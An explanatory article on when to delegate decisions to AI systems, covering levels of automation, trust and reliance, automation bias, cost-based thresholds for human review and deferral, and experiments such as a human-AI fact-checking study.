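# Delegating high-stakes decisions to AI, compared with routine automation

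## What handing a decision to a machine means

Delegating a decision means giving another party the authority to make it on one's behalf. For decades that party has often been a machine, and the arrangement can vary widely. An email provider's spam filter sorts millions of incoming messages a day into the inbox or a junk folder, and no person approves the individual decisions. A criminal court uses an AI system to estimate, from facts such as age and past convictions, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new offence before trial. A judge reads the estimate and then decides whether to release the defendant or hold them in jail.

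The spam filter is routine automation, in which a machine handles frequent, well-understood decisions whose errors do little harm and can usually be reversed. The court's system is decision support, in which a machine recommends and a person makes the final decision. Full delegation in the courtroom would mean that the estimate decided the matter without a judge signing the order. The spam filter already has that authority over email, and people accept it because it can do little damage. In human review, which lies between decision support and full delegation, a person checks a machine's output and can change or stop it. An insurer uses human review if its software settles claims and a clerk can stop any of them before payment.

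### Stakes, uncertainty and autonomy

The stakes of a decision are how much would be lost if it were wrong and whether anyone could undo the loss. Someone can retrieve a misfiled newsletter from the junk folder in seconds. A defendant whom a judge wrongly detains for three weeks may lose a job and can't get the weeks back, while one wrongly released may hurt someone. The size of a loss doesn't determine whether it can be undone. A bank can sometimes recover a large transfer sent to the wrong account, but deleting the only copy of a family photograph is a small loss that is permanent. Stakes also depend more on the individual decision than on the system making it, since the same spam filter that hides newsletters will occasionally hide a job offer until the deadline has passed.

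Uncertainty means that the probabilities of the machine's errors are themselves in doubt, whereas under risk they are known. An email provider is close to risk, because users move misfiled messages out of the junk folder every day, which gives a running count of the mistakes. A court knows much less about its errors. When a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned for trial, so unnecessary detentions can't be counted. An error rate measured in one county may also not hold in the next.

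Autonomy is how much a machine decides and does without a person's approval. The best-known scale for it comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. Later writers condensed its long table into ten lines, roughly as follows.

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything without help |
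| 2 | The computer lists all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts and then informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
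| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person |

The spam filter works at about level 8, because it files the message and lets users check the junk folder if they want to. A court system that prints "release with conditions" works at level 4. A system that prints only a number is harder to place, because a number is not a course of action.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, dealt with this difficulty by splitting the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage at a different level. The spam filter is highly automated at all four. The court's risk-scoring system is high on analysis, low on selection and absent from the last stage, since officers of the court carry out the order. Its level at the information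 stage depends on whether a clerk types in the defendant's history or software pulls it from a database. Parasuraman and colleagues also observed that automation changes what people do as well as taking work off them. A judge with a risk score has the new task of deciding what to do when the score and the judge's own reading of the case disagree.

Critics have objected that the ten levels imply a person must lose some control whenever a machine gains autonomy, and Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. The levels are still useful for describing AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out many steps towards a goal, with little or no approval of each step. One agent can suggest a flight at level 4 and, after the user agrees, rearrange the user's calendar at level 7. The levels don't capture how people actually use a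 system. If a judge signs whatever the system recommends, the system is in practice making the decisions, even though the arrangement is formally level 4.

### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Most researchers define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. The definition comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which places trust in a chain: beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention may lead to behaviour. A judge who expects a risk score to help identify dangerous defendants trusts it. Reliance is the behaviour, meaning whether someone follows the machine's output. A judge who orders detention because the score is high relies on it, whatever the judge thinks of its quality.

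Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities, and distrust falls short of them. People can also rely on a machine too much or too little. Overreliance means following a machine when it is wrong, as when a driver turns into a closed road because the navigation system shows it as open. Underreliance means rejecting a machine when it is right, as when a driver ignores a correct warning of a traffic jam and ends up in it. Older work calls much the same errors misuse and disuse. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance that can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Lee and See illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so risked losing their benefits.

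Complacency is checking a machine less closely than its failures warrant, usually after it has worked well. A driver who reads messages at the wheel after a month of trouble-free self-steering is complacent if the car still fails often enough to need watching. Some reduction in watching is part of relying on such a car, as *How Can I Trust You?* points out in describing vehicles that monitor the road themselves. Algorithm aversion is preferring a human's judgment to an algorithm's even though the algorithm performs better. A doctor shows it by going back to reading scans alone after a diagnostic program misses one tumour, even though the program misses fewer tumours than the doctor does. Deskilling is losing the ability to do a task oneself, which can happen when people rely on a machine for long enough.

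Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that how often people agree with a machine is a poor measure of how well they rely on it. Suppose a tool gives correct yes-or-no advice in 80 cases out of 100. A judge who always follows it gets 80 cases right, while one who follows it only when it is correct gets all 100 right. A third judge, who follows it in 80 cases chosen at random, will on average accept 64 pieces of good advice and 16 of bad, and reject 16 good and 4 bad, for 68 correct decisions. The second and third judges agree with the tool equally often despite their different results, and the first agrees most often without telling good advice from bad. Agreement also includes cases in which the person would have reached the same answer alone. Researchers therefore usually have people decide once before they see the advice and once after, as in 20 of the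 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

### Why trust and reliance need separate measures

Asking people how much they trust a machine is not enough to establish how much they rely on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. A designer who used the ratings alone would overestimate how much behaviour had changed.

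Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found a wider gap between trust and use in a US Army laboratory. Seventeen military aviators completed four trials of a simulated multitasking exercise, with automation available for each of four subtasks and correct either 70 or 90 percent of the time. The task and the workload predicted how much they used the automation, but neither their general propensity to trust technology nor their trust in this system did. Aviators switched the automation on by themselves more often in fast-changing subtasks, and they were more likely to accept a prompt to use it under higher workload. Seventeen people are too few to show that trust has no effect, but the result fits the larger review.

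Trust in a machine and reliance on it may diverge partly because task difficulty pushes them in opposite directions. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that as a task gets harder, a person may rely on the machine more, even where the person would do better alone, while the machine's more frequent visible errors can lower trust. Sometimes people also rely on a machine they distrust because they have no better option. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted teaching assistants but seldom went to them, for fear of looking foolish, and who distrusted AI but used it heavily. One called AI terrible at mathematics and added, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, and the study recorded students' accounts of their habits rather than observing them.

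*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers did not consider risk tools such as COMPAS, a commercial system for predicting reoffending, particularly reliable. They preferred to use the tools anyway because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of the decision. Better information about the tools' accuracy would do little to change this behaviour, since belief in their accuracy was not why people used them.

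### Weak and strong automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other information, including correct information that contradicts it. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a machine's wrong advice. For example, a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because an automated checklist identifies it as the one on fire. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a pilot lets the aircraft drift off its planned altitude because the autopilot raises no alarm, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

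Jovchevski and colleagues, philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology, classify automation bias by what the person does with contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, which overlaps heavily with complacency, the person never looks at it. The researchers cite an experiment by Lyell and colleagues in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised omission errors by 33.3 percent and commission errors by 65.8 percent compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

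In strong automation bias, a person follows the machine despite having seen contrary evidence. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 67 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert dropped their independent assessment for the AI's contradictory figure. The switch improved accuracy 29 times and overturned a correct assessment 38 times. Time pressure made the errors from harmful switches larger but not more frequent.

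A sceptic can reply that these experts may have behaved sensibly, since the study did not control for their confidence and an unsure person who defers to a usually accurate system is not obviously biased. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that overtrust depends on what the system can do, so the user's self-confidence cannot settle whether it occurred. They imagine a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy but defers to a scoring system's high-risk label because the system has generally been right, despite knowing that its training data included too few gig workers like this one. They also cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Among players who had judged their partner very likely to defect, 6 percent cooperated without advice and 44 percent did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice labelled as coming from an expert had no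 significant effect.

The loan officer is the stronger example, because the officer knows of a specific flaw that bears on this applicant. The 38 harmful switches are weaker support, because anyone who defers to a better judge will sometimes abandon a correct answer. They have to be weighed against the switches that helped. The pathology study had 29 of those, so deferring did harm on balance, but only by a small margin.

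The moral argument follows the same division. Weak automation bias is a kind of negligence, because the person had a duty of care and did not look at evidence within reach. Evidence is within reach only if someone with the expertise the role calls for could recognise the contradiction with reasonable effort, so a person with an impossible workload is not negligent. Jovchevski and colleagues apply this to Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to generate lists of targets in Gaza. Analysts reportedly approved its output within seconds in some cases. If the analysts had no time to check, the paper argues, the resulting deaths come from wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias, which moves the blame towards whoever arranged the work.

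Strong automation bias involves deference, which means treating a judgment as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. Jovchevski and colleagues accept deference where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks that people cannot verify in a reasonable time, or at all. They object when someone has reason to think a particular output is wrong and acts on it anyway.

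One part of the argument concerns the person's own autonomy, meaning self-government. Suppose a radiologist sees a lung nodule with irregular edges in a heavy smoker and judges it probably malignant, but discharges the patient because the software classed it as benign. The radiologist has acted against their own belief. The paper acknowledges that this applies only to people who are confident in their judgment. For people who are unsure, it appeals instead to the capacity to revise beliefs. One error need not shake anyone's trust in a good system, but trust that never changes as errors accumulate is no longer under the person's control. The paper adds that institutions can weaken people's sense of being entitled to decide, for instance by requiring a written justification every time they depart from the machine's recommendation.

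The other part is what the person owes to those affected. Courts, hospitals and armies keep a person in the process so that somebody weighs the reasons in each case and can answer for the result. The fact that a system is usually right is a reason to believe it, but Jovchevski and colleagues hold that where basic human interests are at stake, this alone cannot justify an action that goes against the evidence in the case. They consider an error made by deferring to the system in this way morally worse than the same error by a fully autonomous system.

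That last claim is hard to accept without knowing the error rates. If a risk tool predicts better than judges even when judges see contrary signs, judges who insist on their own reasons will wrongly jail or release more people, and those people may care little that someone is accountable for the error. The paper does allow a judge to follow the tool after weighing its output and taking responsibility for the decision. Its objection is therefore to how a judge comes to follow the tool, and that objection cannot establish how often following it is the better choice.

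### What each kind of evidence can answer

Decision theory can identify which arrangement a person should prefer given the probabilities and losses, but it cannot supply those inputs. Laboratory experiments can show what causes people to hand over a decision or follow bad advice, because the experimenter changes one thing at a time and knows the right answer. However, most participants are not professionals. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 studies used novices. Records from courts and hospitals show what professionals do with real cases and what happens to the people concerned, but seldom what would have happened otherwise. Accident investigations can reconstruct how a failure unfolded, but because they start from failures, they cannot show how often the same arrangement works. Tests of AI agents can show what a machine does when nobody approves each step. Logs of people's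 conversations with AI show ordinary use, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they capture what users write next and reveal little about users' beliefs or later decisions.

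## When automation pays if error rates are known

A yes-or-no decision can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm is acting when there was no need, as when an email filter blocks a genuine message. A miss is failing to act when there was a need, as when the filter lets spam through. Someone who knows how likely each error is and how much harm it would do can multiply the two to find the expected loss from acting and from not acting, then choose the option with the smaller loss.

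### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that a case calls for action, A the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)A. Not acting is a mistake with probability p, so its expected loss is pM. Acting is the better choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)A, which rearranges to

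p > A / (A + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent and the best choice is whichever is more likely to be right. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold drops to 10 percent. Doctors can also work backwards from a threshold to the ratio it implies. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10 percent, which implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The rule depends only on this ratio, so nobody has to put an absolute value on a missed cancer to use it.

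When one error costs more than another, it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of it. For a payment of $1,000, a false alarm therefore costs $40 (the annoyance plus the lost earnings) and a miss costs $1,020, so the bank should refuse once the probability of fraud passes 3.8 percent. For a payment of $50 the threshold is 23 percent, so the bank can use the same software for both payments but should set the cut-off according to the amount.

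The harm from an error also depends on what happens after the machine acts. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, tested an early spam filter under three arrangements. If the filter deleted whatever it blocked, they counted one lost genuine message as equal to 999 spam messages let through, so the filter would block a message only if the probability that it was spam exceeded 99.9 percent. If the filter returned the message and asked the sender to resend it to a private address, a ratio of nine to one and a threshold of 90 percent seemed reasonable. If the recipient didn't mind making senders do this, a threshold of 50 percent would be enough.

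Their test collection held 2,893 messages, of which 481 were spam. At the two lower thresholds, the filter was clearly better than no filter. At the 99.9 percent threshold, deleting one genuine message outweighed the benefit of catching all the spam in the collection, and the filter was better than no filter at only one of the settings they tried. They concluded that it was not safe enough to delete mail, although it caught most spam and rarely blocked genuine messages.

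All of this requires calibrated probabilities, meaning that about one in ten of the cases a machine rates at 10 percent actually call for action. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every prediction of a cancer model by ten would not change how it ranks patients, so it would score just as well on any measure of ranking. But a man with a 40 percent risk would hear that his risk was 4 percent and decline the biopsy.

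The same arithmetic can determine whether a person or a machine should do a job. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a criterion based on the miss and false-alarm rates of each, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how often failures occur. Suppose 100 parts in 10,000 are faulty. A machine misses 5 of them and rejects 396 sound parts, while an inspector misses 20 and rejects 99 sound parts. The machine has 15 fewer misses but 297 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss costs at least about 20 times as much as a false alarm. Comparing the two on accuracy alone would favor the inspector, who makes 119 errors to the machine's 401, even when misses are costly enough to make the machine the better choice.

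### When human review pays

An organisation can also combine automation with human review. Suppose the clerk checks each claim that the insurer's software settles before it is paid. Let e be the software's error rate, d the share of its errors that the clerk catches, f the share of its correct outputs that the clerk wrongly changes, L the loss per error and k the cost of one review.

Without review, the expected loss per claim is eL. With review, two kinds of error remain: the machine errors that the clerk fails to catch, at a rate of e(1 − d), and the correct outputs that the clerk spoils, at a rate of (1 − e)f. Subtracting one loss from the other shows that review pays when

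L[ed − (1 − e)f] > k

Suppose an insurer's software is wrong in 2 percent of claims, and a clerk who reviews its outputs catches 40 percent of the errors but spoils 0.2 percent of the correct outputs. Each review costs $4. In 100,000 claims the software makes 2,000 errors. The clerk catches 800 of them and introduces 196 new ones, for 604 fewer errors at a cost of $400,000. Review therefore saves money only if an error costs more than about $662, so the insurer should have the clerk check large claims and let the software process small ones unchecked.

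If the clerk catches only 5 percent of the errors, perhaps through complacency, review removes 100 errors but still introduces 196, for a net increase of 96. No loss per error is high enough to justify the review. Higher stakes make it worse, even though people commonly add a reviewer because the stakes are high. At $100,000 per error, the 96 extra errors cost $9.6 million on top of the clerk's pay.

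The sign of the bracket determines whether high stakes favor review or count against it. The bracket is positive only if d/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. With a 2 percent error rate, the clerk must be more than 49 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one, which at f = 0.2 percent means catching at least 9.8 percent of the errors. The required ratio rises as the machine improves. If the software were wrong in only 0.1 percent of claims, a clerk who caught all 100 errors would still spoil about 200 correct outputs and leave the insurer worse off. Experimenters can measure d by planting errors in a machine's output and counting how many the reviewers find, but f is just as important and easier to overlook.

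*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. A person should check a field if the probability that the machine read it correctly is below 1 − r − k/L, where r is the error rate that remains after review, k is the cost of a check and L is the cost of a misreading. If r is 0.5 percent and a check costs $4, the threshold is 95.5 percent for a field whose misreading would cost $100 and about 99.5 percent for one whose misreading would cost $10,000. A single threshold for the whole document would therefore lead to unnecessary checks on the first field or too few on the second.

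A reviewer can also check only part of a draft. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which the reviewer was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that could look up the lines of a company's financial statement one at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. A full check of nine lines took 27 minutes, so it was better than no check if more than 4.5 percent of drafts contained an error. One lookup caught 32 percent of the defective drafts, three caught 48 percent and nine caught them all. On those figures, a single lookup took less time on average than either a full check or no check, counting the time lost to missed errors, at error rates of both 2 and 5 percent. The saving over the next-best option was less than a minute per draft at 2 percent and about four minutes at 5 percent. The model made little use of partial checks.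 With a known error rate of 5 percent, it checked every line in 54 percent of its reviews.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

Most classifiers also produce a probability, so an organisation can use selective automation, in which the machine decides cases where that probability is close to 0 or 1 and people decide the rest. Suppose the insurer's software can flag the 10 percent of claims whose classifications are least certain, and these contain 60 percent of its errors. The error rate among the flagged claims is then 12 percent. If the better clerk reviews only these claims and performs as before, review pays once an error costs about $87, instead of $662. Even the clerk who catches 5 percent of errors now does more good than harm, and is worth paying if an error costs more than about $943.

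The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer goes back at least to Chow (1970). If declining carries a fixed penalty c, and a wrong answer a penalty of 1, the machine should answer only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c. A fixed penalty doesn't account for the person who must then decide the case and may get it wrong. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced "learning to defer", which trains the machine on the final result of the whole system, including that person's decisions.

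Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but does badly on the kind that lacks pigment. Chow's rule would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the program should decide them despite its uncertainty and send the doctor more of the cases that the doctor knows well. They proved that their method reduces to Chow's rule if the person's expected error is the same in every case. Because they lacked real decision records, they tested the method on partly synthetic data with simulated decision-makers.

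Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, strengthened the method's mathematical basis. When all errors are equally harmful, the best rule is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the machine to be right. They showed that if the machine has limited capacity, this rule can give poor results when applied in an obvious way, by training the most accurate machine possible, estimating the expert's reliability and comparing the two case by case. They imagine a population of two groups in which the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained on everybody is mediocre on both groups. It would be better to train it for the smaller group alone and send everyone else to the expert, even though that classifier would score worse if tested on the whole population.

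The more elaborate methods don't always perform better in practice. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be too warm for migrating salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. With a perfect expert, a day predicted to be safe should go to review if the chance of error is above 1 percent, and a day predicted to be too warm only if the chance is above 33 percent.

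In Yu and colleagues' test, Chow's rule cost 0.416 per day, compared with 0.567 for a model trained to predict errors from six kinds of signal. Two versions of learning to defer cost 1.048 and 1.310, more than the 0.596 for a fully automatic system with a cost-adjusted threshold. The comparison somewhat disadvantages learning to defer, because Yu and colleagues kept the prediction model fixed, which ruled out the joint training that Mozannar and Sontag recommend. The trained error predictor beat Chow's rule on six of 12 off-the-shelf prediction models. The model was right on about 93 percent of the days it referred to a reviewer, so a reviewer with 90 percent accuracy lowered the accuracy of the whole system and one with 95 percent raised it.

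### A test with human fact-checkers

Studies of this kind mostly treat the person's accuracy as fixed for each case. But people may try less hard, or judge differently, depending on what the machine tells them and which cases it leaves to them. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky measured this response and designed a policy around it.

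Agarwal and colleagues base their method on a single curve, V(x), which gives the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing an AI's calibrated probability x that the statement is true. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer should therefore automate cases where V(x) is lower than that and leave cases where it is higher to a person. They call the curve a sufficient statistic because a designer who has it, and knows how often the AI gives each probability, needs no separate theory of people's biases or effort. This assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or how the AI arrived at it.

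In July 2024, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements were true. The statements came from a database of claims about Wikipedia content, and about 65 percent were true. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. For each statement, they also saw an estimate of the probability that it was true from GPT-4o, then a leading model, which had no internet access. Participants were right 73.5 percent of the time, compared with the 73.3 percent they would have scored by copying the AI.

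Although the averages were similar, participants did much better than the AI in some cases and worse in others. When the AI's probability was 50 percent, its prediction was no better than a coin toss, but participants were right 62 percent of the time. When it was below 33 percent or above 69 percent, they did worse than if they had copied the AI. The curve of participants' accuracy against the AI's probability was lowest in the middle and rose towards both ends. With that shape, replacing the AI's exact figure with a vaguer one can only reduce accuracy, so people should see the exact figure in every case they handle.

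Agarwal and colleagues used the curve to predict the results of different policies. In September 2024, they tested five of them on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy.

| Policy | Accuracy expected from the first stage | Accuracy observed |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides below 33% and above 69%; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
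| AI decides below about 40% and above about 68%; people decide the rest without its help | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities (low, middling, high) | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without the AI's help | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Selective automation was 2.6 percentage points better than having people make every decision with AI advice, and 1.6 points better than full automation. Showing people the AI's probability on the doubtful cases added 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance, so nearly all the benefit of combining people and AI came from dividing the cases between them. Many institutions prefer to have a person see the AI's estimate and make every final decision, but this did no better than the AI alone.

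All predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest gap was for people working without help, who did better than predicted, probably because statements on which the AI had high confidence were also somewhat easier for people. Under the three-probability policy, a method that holds human accuracy fixed would have predicted 61 percent accuracy for statements in the low group and 74 percent for those in the high group. Participants achieved 73 and 78 percent, close to the 73 and 79 percent that the curve predicted.

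To find out why participants gave the AI too little weight, Agarwal and colleagues compared their answers with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same information. Correcting participants' excessive faith in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, out of a possible 2.2, while correcting their lack of faith in the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true. Participants also spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was evenly divided, but this made their own information only modestly worse. The analysis of causes needed stronger assumptions than the main experiment and was not part of the plan registered in advance. Agarwal had earlier found that professional radiologists gave the AI too little weight without overrating themselves, so the explanation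 may not carry over to experts.

The recommended policy is to automate the cases on which the AI is confident and give people the rest, along with the AI's probability for each. If a law or institution requires a person to make every decision, that person should see the AI's probability. A three-level signal works about as well as the exact number.

As the AI improves, the best policy sends fewer decisions to people. Agarwal and colleagues combined their original curve with new assessments from GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026 that could search the web. The model alone classified 86.4 percent of statements correctly. The best policy would still send 13.9 percent of statements to people, down from 45.5 percent with GPT-4o, but this would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points. Having people make every decision with the model's advice would lower accuracy to 83.0 percent.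 The results involving people are calculations, because participants never saw the newer model's output. The figures probably understate the model's accuracy, because in a check of 20 cases where it disagreed with the database, the database's label was wrong or ambiguous in 12.

Designers shouldn't apply the boundaries of 33 and 69 percent to a court or a hospital, because the experiment used amateurs and neutral statements and counted every error equally. If wrongly calling a statement true were nine times as bad as wrongly calling it false, an AI deciding alone should call a statement true only when its confidence is above 90 percent, and the range worth leaving to people would also change. The method can account for this by measuring expected loss instead of accuracy, but someone would have to collect a new curve from people who do the actual work.

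### Too much reliance or poor discrimination

People with a machine's advice may do worse than they could because they follow it too often or too seldom, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues distinguish these causes in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024). They object to the common practice of counting every accepted piece of bad advice as overreliance, since even a sensible person will accept some. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when its recommendation differs from the person's own. Overreliance and underreliance are levels above and below that of an ideally rational decision-maker with the same information.

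For example, a person and an AI might disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, with the AI right in 70 and the person in 30. Always following the AI is better than always following the person and gives 70 correct decisions, which Guo and colleagues call the baseline. If the case files contain enough information for a rational decision-maker to tell every time who is right, the benchmark is 100, and combining the person's and the AI's answers can add at most 30 correct decisions.

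A real person follows the AI in 80 cases, 60 in which it is right and 20 in which it is wrong, and makes 70 correct decisions. Someone who also followed it in 80 cases but chose them perfectly would make 90. The difference of 20 is the discrimination loss, caused by following the AI in the wrong cases. The remaining 10, between 90 and a perfect score of 100, are the reliance loss, caused by following it too often. The reliance loss is only a third of the available improvement of 30, so urging this person to be more sceptical would address the smaller problem.

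Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow its advice somewhat more often than they should have, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting advice on the wrong questions, and the explanations did not significantly reduce that loss.

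In an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from hearing both. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people and AI doing better together. Researchers using this method have to estimate the ideal decision-maker's score from the same data, and noise in the data can inflate that score and so exaggerate the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with an estimate that errs in the other direction and reached the same conclusions.

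Discrimination matters for the insurer's clerk too. A manager who tells the clerk to overrule the software more often will raise both d and f. If 2 percent of outputs are wrong and the clerk picks the extra cases at random, the clerk will spoil 49 correct outputs for every error caught. Review improves only if the clerk can tell which outputs are wrong, for instance by seeing a document the software didn't have.

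## What changes with unknown error rates, irreversible harm and autonomy

The insurer could work out when to pay for a clerk because it knew its software's error rate, could put a price on each mistake and could stop a payment before it went out. If a risk score determined a court's orders, the court would face an uncertain error rate and losses it couldn't undo, and nobody could object before an order took effect.

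### Choosing with an unknown error rate

The economist Knight (1921) introduced the distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. Under risk, a decision-maker can group a case with many similar ones and knows how outcomes are distributed in the group, by calculation, as with dice, or from records, as in insurance. Under uncertainty, the case is too unusual to be grouped this way. Knight thought the difference seldom matters for conduct in a single case, because people form an estimate and act on it either way. He added that sensible people rarely treat a decision as a one-off, since other cases may make up for a loss. He made an exception for decisions on which someone's whole fortune or life depends.

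Later theorists doubted that uncertainty was distinct from risk. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices obey certain axioms acts as if they had assigned a probability to every event, so an observer could infer those probabilities from their bets. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gave two examples in which reasonable people don't act as if they had assigned such probabilities.

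In one of Ellsberg's examples, an urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A player wins $100 for drawing a ball of a named colour. Most people Ellsberg asked didn't mind which colour they bet on, but they preferred the known urn for both colours. No probabilities fit this pattern. If a player prefers the known urn for red because they think red is less than 50 percent likely in the other, they must think black is more than 50 percent likely there, and should prefer the unknown urn for black.

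The other example uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, yet prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with a prize for yellow added to each. The reversal violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which holds that an outcome common to two options shouldn't affect the choice between them.

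Ellsberg thought people made these choices because they weigh the quality of their information as well as the payoffs and likelihoods. He called information ambiguous if it was scanty, unreliable or conflicting. People who could first draw two or four balls from the unknown urn were only somewhat less reluctant to bet on it. This evidence came from informal interviews, not controlled experiments, but several thoughtful people, including Savage, stood by their choices after seeing that they conflicted with the axioms.

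Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that a journal published in 1989, supplied a rule that fits such choices. The decision-maker keeps a set C of probability distributions instead of settling on one, works out the expected utility of each option under every distribution in the set, and chooses the option whose lowest figure is highest:

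choose f to maximise the minimum, over all P in C, of E_P[u(f)]

A bet on red wins half the time with the known urn but might never win with the unknown one, so the known urn is better when bets are judged by their worst-case odds. The same holds for black. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people follow this rule if their preferences satisfy a short list of axioms. Under the distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, someone indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. For example, if a coin toss decides whether a bet on the unknown urn is on red or black, the bet wins half the time whatever the urn contains, so mixing the two bets removes the ambiguity.

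Suppose a person errs in 5 percent of cases. A machine erred in 2 percent of its tests, but there is a one-in-ten chance that its true rate is 20 percent on the unfamiliar cases it will handle. Its expected error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 percent. Over 1,000 cases, the machine would be expected to make 38 errors and the person 50, so anyone minimising expected loss would choose the machine. Anyone applying maxmin to the two possible rates would compare the worst cases, 200 errors for the machine and 50 for the person, and choose the person.

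Expected loss uses everything the decision-maker knows. An organisation that faced this choice many times would make fewer errors by always using the machine, provided the one-in-ten figure was right on average. Maxmin in this form ignores that figure, and would still favour the person if the chance of the bad rate were one in a million. But if nobody has tried the machine on unfamiliar cases, the figure is a guess, and a wrong guess could change the choice, because the person also has the lower expected loss once the chance exceeds one in six. Maxmin doesn't need the guess and caps the expected error rate at 5 percent. A low average loss also matters less where the loss falls on one defendant, because correct decisions about other people can't compensate that defendant.

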